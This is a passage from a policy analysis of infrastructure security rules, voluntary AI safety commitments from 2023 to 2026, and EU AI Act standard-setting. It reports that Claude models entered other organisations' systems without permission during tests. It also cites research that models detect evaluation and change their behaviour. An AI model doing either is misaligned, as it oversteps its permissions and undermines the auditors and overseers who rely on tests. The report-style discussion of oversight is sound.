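The grid standards support the complaint that fixed rules change slowly. In July 2016 FERC ordered NERC to write a standard on security risks from suppliers. FERC approved the standard in October 2018, and it became enforceable in October 2020, more than four years after the order. Utilities could prepare in the meantime, and the last few months were a delay for the pandemic.

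NERC can move faster. After gunmen damaged a large substation in California in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on physical attacks, and NERC met the deadline. Updating that standard has been much slower. In December 2022, after gunfire at two substations in North Carolina cut power to about 45,000 customers, FERC ordered NERC to study whether the standard was still adequate. FERC approved a revised version on 10 September 2026, with a compliance deadline of 1 October 2028, almost six years after it ordered the study, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026).

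Some of this time goes into comments and repeated votes, which can catch mistakes like the password rule for pipelines. Utilities would need some of it to buy and install equipment under any procedure. The votes are the hardest part to defend, because the companies that must obey a standard can send it back to the drafting team. This veto is limited, because NERC's trustees have special powers to act if the voters block something that FERC has ordered.

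### Comparing pipelines and the grid

The 2022 pipeline directive shows that a rule can be both binding and flexible. Companies choose their methods, but they must have a plan that TSA accepts and that inspectors can enforce. The grid standards leave each utility less choice but give the industry as a whole more influence over the text. In both cases a government agency can reject what the industry proposes, and both agencies have done so. Letting companies classify their own equipment worked badly under both the voluntary pipeline guidelines and the first binding grid standards, so this kind of flexibility seems risky whether or not a rule is binding.

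The comparison cannot show which system prevents more attacks, because successful attacks on control systems are rare. If a strict regime halved the yearly chance of a major shutdown from 2% to 1%, the chance of having no shutdown in 15 years would rise from 74% to 86%. A single event such as the Colonial attack is therefore weak evidence about whether the pipeline rules were worse than the grid rules. The attack was also on Colonial's business network, and the grid standards mostly cover the systems that run the grid, so an electric utility could have had the same unprotected account without breaking them.

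Counting smaller attacks would help if companies reported them all. GAO noted that the energy sector accounted for 35% of the 796 incidents that critical infrastructure organisations reported to DHS from 2013 to 2015. But reporting was largely voluntary, so energy companies may have been attacked more often, or they may have been better at detecting and reporting attacks. Violations found by auditors would be a more useful measure, because auditors can find them without an attack, but little information about them is public. TSA treats operators' compliance records as sensitive, and in 2020 the staffs of FERC and NERC decided to stop publishing the details of cybersecurity violations because attackers might use them.

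## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, 2023–2026

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made safety promises to the White House and at an international summit, and have written their own safety policies. Each company decides whether to make a promise, and usually decides what it means and whether the company has kept it. No federal agency can enforce these promises the way federal inspectors can cite a pipeline company that ignores its approved security plan.

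### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments that the Biden administration had negotiated with them. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to

- test models with "red teams", people inside and outside the company who try to make a model do something dangerous;
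- share information about risks with governments and with each other;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned and that a thief could use to run it;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and risks;
- do research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy; and
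- use AI to help with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The wording of the commitments left the companies a lot of room. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and that the September version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. One promise reads "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to say what would break it. The companies promised to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but accepted no penalties for breaking them.

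Thomas Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that enforcing the companies' voluntary promises was the job of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Wheeler (2023), in *Supreme Court's Major Questions Doctrine and AI Regulation*). The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a broken public promise may count as deception. That would work better for a definite promise, such as publishing a report, than for a vague one, such as "empowering" a team. *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, an article in Tech Policy Press, objected that academics and civil society groups had little part in shaping the commitments.

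### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Besides large American developers, they included Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

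A few companies already had such frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. They differ in detail, but most work roughly like this:

1. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon.
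2. It tests each new model for signs of that ability.
3. If the model has it, or comes close, the company adds the safeguards that the framework lists, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection for the model's weights.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds back the release or, at higher levels of danger, stops training.

This is a management-based rule that a company writes for itself, without an inspector. Most of the difficulty is in the second step. Suppose a company asks 80 novices to plan a laboratory procedure, half with the model's help and half with only the internet. Twelve of the 40 with the model succeed, compared with five of the other 40. The model seems to help a lot, but with groups this small the difference could still be due to chance. A cautious company would treat the result as a warning, while a company in a hurry could call it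 inconclusive, and both could say they had followed their framework.

Even so, frameworks have sometimes changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and extra filters because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with a new product two months later.

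### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues, at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, made the most thorough check of the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the original text, then searched each company's public documents, up to 31 December 2024, for evidence that it had met each one. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest and attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording.

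The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, but the eight companies that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Some indicators were much easier to meet than others.

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
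| Share information on risks through such a forum | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk on the list | 2 |
| Give safety teams real power | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

A company that reports what its model can do is also advertising it, so the perfect score on that indicator is weak evidence that the promise had an effect. The whole group earned its score for joining a forum through membership of a single consortium, which a government institute had set up.

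The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but that can't be right. Eleven companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three indicators, so the average could not exceed 21%.) They scored second lowest on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. They scored highest on watermarking, at 92%, but half of them made no audio or image models and so met most of those indicators automatically. The companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

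The study could count only what companies had published, which is its main limitation. Apart from reports on their models, the companies had never promised to publish anything. A company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it, so the 17% measures disclosure at least as much as security. In other respects, the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

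The study also cannot show that the promises caused anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum may have helped its members comply, but its members were the companies that already did the most safety work. The same self-selection problem complicates research on the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

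A high score for watermarking can hide a weak watermark. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025, since updated) reports a small test of watermarks from Google and Meta. In text and audio, the watermark was detectable in nine of ten original samples but in only one of 20 samples after ordinary edits, such as paraphrasing or a change of playback speed. In images and video, it was still detectable in 19 of 20 edited samples. Nobody has set a standard for how much editing a watermark should survive, so a company can adopt a weak watermark and say that it has met its commitment.

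OpenAI developed a watermark for text but held it back. This did not break its voluntary promise, which covered only audio and images. In 2026 it introduced a text watermark in the EU, where the law requires companies to mark AI-generated content, and made it optional for users elsewhere. In this case a legal duty probably had more effect than voluntary promises.

### Late reports and looser frameworks

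The 2023 signatories had promised to publish a safety report for every significant new model, but some reports came late or not at all. Google released a public test version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short safety document, about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published the model card in August.

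The promises did not define "significant" or say whether a test version counts as a release, so the companies could defend some of these choices. But a safety report is most useful before the public starts using the model.

Some companies also missed the Seoul deadline. About a dozen had published frameworks by early 2025, but Mistral had not. xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI and Mistral, which had both signed in Seoul, and to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had not. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules and its choice of criteria reflects that, but it does not mark every company down. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition.

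Companies could also change the promises themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so it could adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment. The clause is understandable, but it lets the least careful developer influence the others' standards.

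### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had made the strongest promise of this kind. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and adopted a policy that relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic cited competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026).

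The argument about competition is reasonable. If one developer stops and the others continue, dangerous models will probably arrive at about the same time, and the company that stopped will have less money and influence to make them safer. However, Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have competitors. A promise to pause matters only when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic gave up its promise as its potential losses were growing.

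Its reasons are also a good argument for binding rules, because a rule that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of pausing alone. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been the most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development across the industry. His position fits the company's explanation but does not restore the protection the old promise offered.

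On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself but "races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories, some of whom run AI companies, included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster.

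Anthropic did change its pause commitment, but the statement's claim that it weakened its pledges "quietly" is harder to accept, since the company gave public reasons. The statement also accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which suggests entry-barrier capture. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a further accusation from the Center for AI Safety that the company lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, which suggests weakening capture. The statement contains no evidence for either accusation, and only the record of what Anthropic asked legislators to do could settle them.

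The usual defence of companies in Anthropic's position is that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, answered this in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026). He was unsure whether building the technology under such conditions could be right, but argued that a company that takes on that responsibility must do everything in its power to change the conditions.

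The statement singles out Anthropic, although its preamble acknowledges that the company's rivals are in the same race. Companies that never promised to pause cannot be criticized for breaking that promise. If critics punish only broken promises, companies will have a reason to promise less, which is a drawback of relying on reputation to enforce promises.

### The White House accord of September 2026

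The Trump administration first sought a different kind of voluntary arrangement. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order that asked developers for access to advanced models about a month before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The shorter period suits developers, but the change alone does not show that they caused it. The government kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In September, advocacy groups wrote to the president asking him to publish it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until the government publishes it, outsiders cannot judge whether companies are following it.

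Meanwhile Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had got out of control during tests. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. On 29 September Trump and the heads of several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

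The accord is two pages long and has four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the White House published a timetable that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. By then SpaceX had bought xAI and appeared in its place. The table combines the accord and the timetable, using the deadlines in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Commitment | What the company should do | Deadline |
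|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from hacking | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checks | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
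| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of the board receive reports and make sure that staff fix problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The accord creates no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), an Axios article, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball noted that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but not the FTC. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the accord was only a start, and its text leaves open turning the measures into law.

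The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who inside a company should be responsible for safety, and its December deadlines make it possible to tell whether a company is late. It is less useful to outsiders because, as Mascellino describes them, none of the four commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditors

The audit could add more to the earlier promises than any other part of the accord, because it would bring in someone from outside the company. But Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. In Desai's example, a developer could hire a firm to examine a narrow set of controls, some of which the firm had helped design, and customers could then mistake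 a favourable report for approval of the whole system.

Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells such assessments, and would probably gain from a rule that only accredited firms could do them. But the criticism is sound. Under the accord, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody is responsible for checking the auditor's work. The developer also writes the minimum standards it will be audited against. These are due a month after it must hire the auditor, so the auditor may start before they are settled.

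Publicly traded American companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. But a 2002 law bars those firms from selling many other services to the same client and requires a public board to inspect their work. Such safeguards can weaken, as they did when SEC staff let the investment banks' internal auditors do the outside auditors' job.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives better evidence that these arrangements matter. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo and three other economists instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. They reported in 2013 that these auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and that the factories then reduced their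 pollution. AI safety is much harder to measure than factory smoke, but auditors paid by the AI companies they assess have the same incentive to please their clients.

AI also brings a problem that auditors of factories and accounts do not have. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that recent models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this. An honest and independent auditor could therefore still approve a dangerous model, so technical skill matters as much as independence.

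### The case for voluntary promises

The strongest argument for the commitments is speed. The first companies signed less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, long before any legislature could have written detailed rules, and companies can revise a framework in weeks. Defenders of flexibility could point to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, who said in September 2026 that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals that a House task force on AI had published less than two years before. But Johnson also blamed a lack of consensus, and legislators who use the pace of change as a reason to wait may never act. An essay in the magazine City Journal goes further and argues that self-regulation offers the best prospect of sensible measures, since many voters do not know which party has the better plan for AI.

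Companies' voluntary promises also outlasted an executive order. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Nemecek and colleagues are less hopeful, arguing that companies are unlikely to keep costly promises when political pressure fades.

The commitments gave outsiders written promises to check, and Wang and colleagues could not have scored 16 companies without them. In 2024 a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information. Also in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let a government institute test their models directly. Nobody knows how much of this would have happened without the commitments.

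Later laws adopted some of the same ideas and wording. California, for example, now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can enforce what had been a promise that companies could rewrite at will. This can be a sensible way to make rules, because companies try out practices and lawmakers copy the ones that work, but it also means that much of the rules' initial content came from the industry.

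The evidence does not show that the commitments are regulatory capture. The companies had an obvious interest in promises they could interpret themselves, but the commitments would count as capture only if they had replaced or weakened a stronger rule. The 2023 commitments did not, since Biden's binding order came only three months later. The 2026 accord looks more suspicious because Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and presented the accord as protection. But he already opposed legislation before the accord, and there is no public evidence that the companies offered to sign in exchange for his opposition.

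## Who wrote the detailed rules under the EU AI Act

AI developers that made only promises in Washington have legal duties in the European Union. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, allows fines for violations, but many of its requirements are too general for an engineer to follow, so others fill in the details. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, a committee of the European standards bodies drafts technical standards. For general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, a group of independent chairs wrote a code of practice. Both arrangements resemble co-regulation, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether the result is good enough.

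### Why the Act leaves out the details

The EU has regulated products this way since 1985. A law sets "essential requirements", and standards bodies work out how to meet them. For example, the law may say that a toy must not catch fire easily, and the standard then sets how fast a flame may spread over a teddy bear's fur. Once the Commission is satisfied with a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. A company may use another method, but it must then prove that the method meets the legal requirement, so most follow the standard.

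This division of work spares legislators from having to understand fabric chemistry and lets engineers update a standard without a vote in the European Parliament. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), a critic of the AI standards, accepts that a law containing every technical detail would be even more complicated.

AI is a harder case because the Act also protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Article 9 says that the risk left over after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable". Engineers can measure how fast a flame spreads, but deciding how many qualified applicants a hiring program may wrongly reject is partly a political choice. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of the standards committee, also pointed out that standards tend to prescribe a process rather than a result, which makes the result harder to enforce.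 His comment appears in *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, set up the committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts draft the text in working groups, and national delegations vote on it. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment, and normally to a final vote. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote, and the Commission assesses the finished standard. Four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment receive EU money to take part, but they cannot vote either.

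### From Article 17 to a draft standard

Article 17 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, which is a documented set of procedures on 13 subjects, including testing, data management and reporting serious incidents. A company that sells hiring software must have a procedure for testing it. The Act doesn't say how many tests to run, on which applicants, or what result should stop the product's release.

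In May 2023, a year before legislators adopted the Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including quality management. ISO and IEC, the global standards bodies, were close to finishing a standard on nearly the same subject, which they published that December as ISO/IEC 42001. According to an unnamed expert who sat on both the global committee and JTC 21, its European counterpart, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use it. A Microsoft employee edited both the global standard and the European one.

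The global standard did not fit the Act, although it had an advantage for companies that sell in many countries, which would need only one set of procedures. The standard deals with how an organisation manages itself, while the Act deals with the safety of a product. The two also define risk differently. Suppose tests show that the hiring software often rejects people whose careers were interrupted by illness, and that fixing this would delay a profitable launch. Under the global definition, the company could weigh the harm to applicants against its own lost business. Under the Act, risk means harm to people's health, safety or rights, and the company must reduce it as far as is technically feasible.

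JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the global standard line by line, keep what fitted and rewrite the rest. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission also examined ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17. In October 2025 the European draft, prEN 18286, became the first standard written for the Act to reach a public enquiry.

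This is the best-documented attempt by large companies to shape the standards, and it failed on the main question. The companies still gained something from writing the global text first, because the European experts started from existing text. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were very similar to global ones. It could identify an editor for seven of the global standards, and six of those had an editor from a company.

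### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for one, so the group compiled its own. It identified 143 people by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, adding others whom members had named in their posts, and finding a few more through conference biographies.

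| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership, although several insiders thought it looked accurate. It saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online. That is doubtful, because consultants may win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while civil servants gain little from doing so.

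The missing members could greatly change the share from companies and consultancies. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, sent in January 2025, gives the number of registered experts as more than 200. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 on the list were real members, that share could be between 39% and 68%.

The Commission's own statements about who takes part also differ. In the January 2025 response, it acknowledged that industry still provided the majority of participants and called this a normal feature of highly technical work. A year later, replying to an official inquiry, it cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

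Both counts could be right. A self-employed consultant may well tick the box for "independent", and without the 24 consultants, the industry share in Corporate Europe Observatory's count drops from 55% to 38%. The difference therefore depends heavily on who the consultants' clients are, which they do not have to declare. The Commission gave no response rate for the questionnaire, and the full results are on a platform that only registered participants can use.

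A headcount is also an imperfect measure of influence. Every expert can speak in the working groups, but the national delegations vote, and a multinational with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One unnamed expert described a meeting in which people from seven countries backed the same point and turned out to have the same manager. Corporate Europe Observatory's press release, *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), reported that Microsoft employees regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations. Companies made up between 50% and 58% of the national AI committees in France, Britain and the Netherlands, the three countries where the group could obtain membership lists.

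These facts are better evidence of opportunities to influence the standards than of actual influence. Delegation leaders must present the position their national committee agreed, not an employer's. Small firms also have some power in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents them, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But official participant numbers overstate the resources of the smaller participants. An official of one national committee said that about 20 people followed its work in practice and no more than five wrote the standards.

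CEN and CENELEC defended their procedures in an annex to the Commission's reply. Their rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate on a standard, and the draft later opens to everyone in a public enquiry. They said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. But the ETUC, which coordinates the newsletter, warns readers in it that all current projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details (*AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

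### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration by EU institutions. The organisation wanted the Commission to ensure that the experts' employers, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes were made public, and that interests were better balanced. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September.

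The complaint relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that the Commission must monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail. In March 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, which the Commission had until then refused to release. Two groups that campaign for public access to the law had brought the case, and Euronews (2024) reported that the judges overturned a lower court's decision in the Commission's favour.

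Anjinho asked how these rulings fitted with the Commission's statement that it was "not responsible for the content" the standards bodies produced or for how they produced it. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. About a dozen had reviewed every draft in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail, the overlap between standards, and their structure and scope. The Commission decided to use its own staff for the final assessment, although it has used the consultancy EY to check other standards. EY advises companies in the industry and takes part in JTC 21.

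The Commission conceded little on transparency. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 ruling did not cover drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It said it did not know who employed the experts, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed them. It refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to these experts, saying the rules would exclude every company that sells AI systems.

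This last argument is a sound one against excluding AI companies, since a committee without them would lack much of the expertise it needs. But publishing the name of an expert's employer or main client would not exclude anyone. The Commission's ignorance of these ties also weakens its claim to monitor the process closely, because an official who sees seven delegates agree cannot easily tell whether they represent seven interests or one.

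Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of the substance was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions.

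The decision answers the charge that the Commission neglected its duties, but it does not settle who influenced the drafts, which she was not asked to decide. The Commission may soon have a better tool than encouragement, because in October 2026 it proposed a new law on European standard-setting. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the aims as faster work and more representation for smaller companies. Legislators could also use the law to require experts to disclose whom they represent.

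### Why the standards were late

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, to be ready by the end of April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| April 2025 | The deadline passes without the standards |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt a fast-track procedure |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| July 2026 | The amendment enters into force, six days before most of those duties were due to apply |

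The fast-track decision let a standard that passed its public enquiry be published without a separate final vote. It also gave a small group of experts the job of finishing the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Both measures save time by removing a chance to object. Without a final vote, national bodies cannot reject the text that comes out of the enquiry. Consumer groups and trade unions lose more from the smaller drafting group, because they have no vote and must rely on persuading the other experts.

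Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the legislators' stated reasons: the standards were late, national authorities and assessment bodies were set up late, and keeping the old date would have raised the cost of compliance too much.

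The delay will have lasting effects on some products. A company that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could therefore escape rules that would have applied under the original timetable. Frequent updates may limit this advantage for software, but the exemption would also give companies a reason to avoid significant improvements.

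An unrealistic timetable best explains why the standards were late. European standards commonly take about three years, and the deadline came only nine months after the Act entered into force. JTC 21 had started earlier, but it was working from a text that legislators were still changing. It also had to write standards for fundamental rights, which no harmonised standard had covered before. Many governments were also late in setting up their authorities, a delay nobody blames on JTC 21.

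Committee procedure added to the delays. National delegations must consult their own committees, and the working groups seek consensus, so a few determined experts can hold up a text. Industry contributed to the delays, as the quality management dispute shows. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately delaying the European work to keep standard-setting at the global level. They offered no direct evidence, and until late 2025 the strategy would have been risky, because companies would have had to obey the Act even without a standard.

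Industry pressure may better explain how the EU responded to the missing standards. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause, yet the Commission proposed one within five months. The Commission could have written its own "common specifications", which the Act allows as a substitute for a missing standard, but it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any and might issue guidance instead.

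Weakening capture is therefore only a reasonable suspicion here. The European Parliament and the member states changed the date openly, for reasons that were largely true. They also tightened the Act in the same regulation by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the legal text, shows that the Commission's AI Office gained stronger enforcement powers. An industry that had captured the process would probably not have asked for the ban or the stronger powers.

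### Drafting the code of practice

Under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, every developer must document its models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used in training, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. The Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025 to explain how to meet these duties.

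The AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions before drafting began. Participants could comment on each draft. Model developers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend.

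The chairs wrote the text, although Corporate Europe Observatory had predicted that the developers would do most of the work. Private workshops still gave the developers an advantage that is hard to measure, since other participants could not hear or answer their arguments. The workshops had a practical justification, because only the developers knew whether a proposed test was feasible on their own models. Publishing minutes would have met much of the objection to holding the workshops in private.

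| Version | Date | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | An outline of risks and measures, with many open questions |
| Second draft | December 2024 | More detail, including indicators for measuring compliance |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Fewer indicators, 16 commitments on safety and security, and illegal discrimination moved to a list of optional risks |
| Final code | July 2025 | Three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last with ten commitments |

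In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, publicly called the requirements unworkable and said the company would not sign the code as it stood. Kent Walker, his counterpart at Google, criticised the provisions on copyright and outside testing. The third draft, published in March, was shorter and gave developers more freedom.

The draft also drew objections from the other side. Associations of authors, publishers and musicians rejected its weaker copyright measures, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that developers would be able to ignore risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final code partly reversed these changes. It names four risks that every developer of a powerful model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also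 consider whether their models create other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The chairs kept outside testing, with exceptions, for example where a model is similar to one already known to be safe.

Industry won some changes and lost others. The code was revised after companies objected, which is consistent with their having weakened it, but the chairs had another reason to shorten it. A code that went beyond the Act would have been easy to challenge in court, and few companies would have signed it. Outsiders can compare the published drafts of the code, whereas nobody outside JTC 21 could do the same for the standards in the years before the public enquiry.

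The code still leaves plenty to interpretation. Commitment 8 requires a developer to decide who inside the company is responsible for managing systemic risk. In October 2026, 15 months after the final text, the EU published the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to read this commitment. It distinguishes four roles:

- risk oversight, which might belong to a committee of the board;
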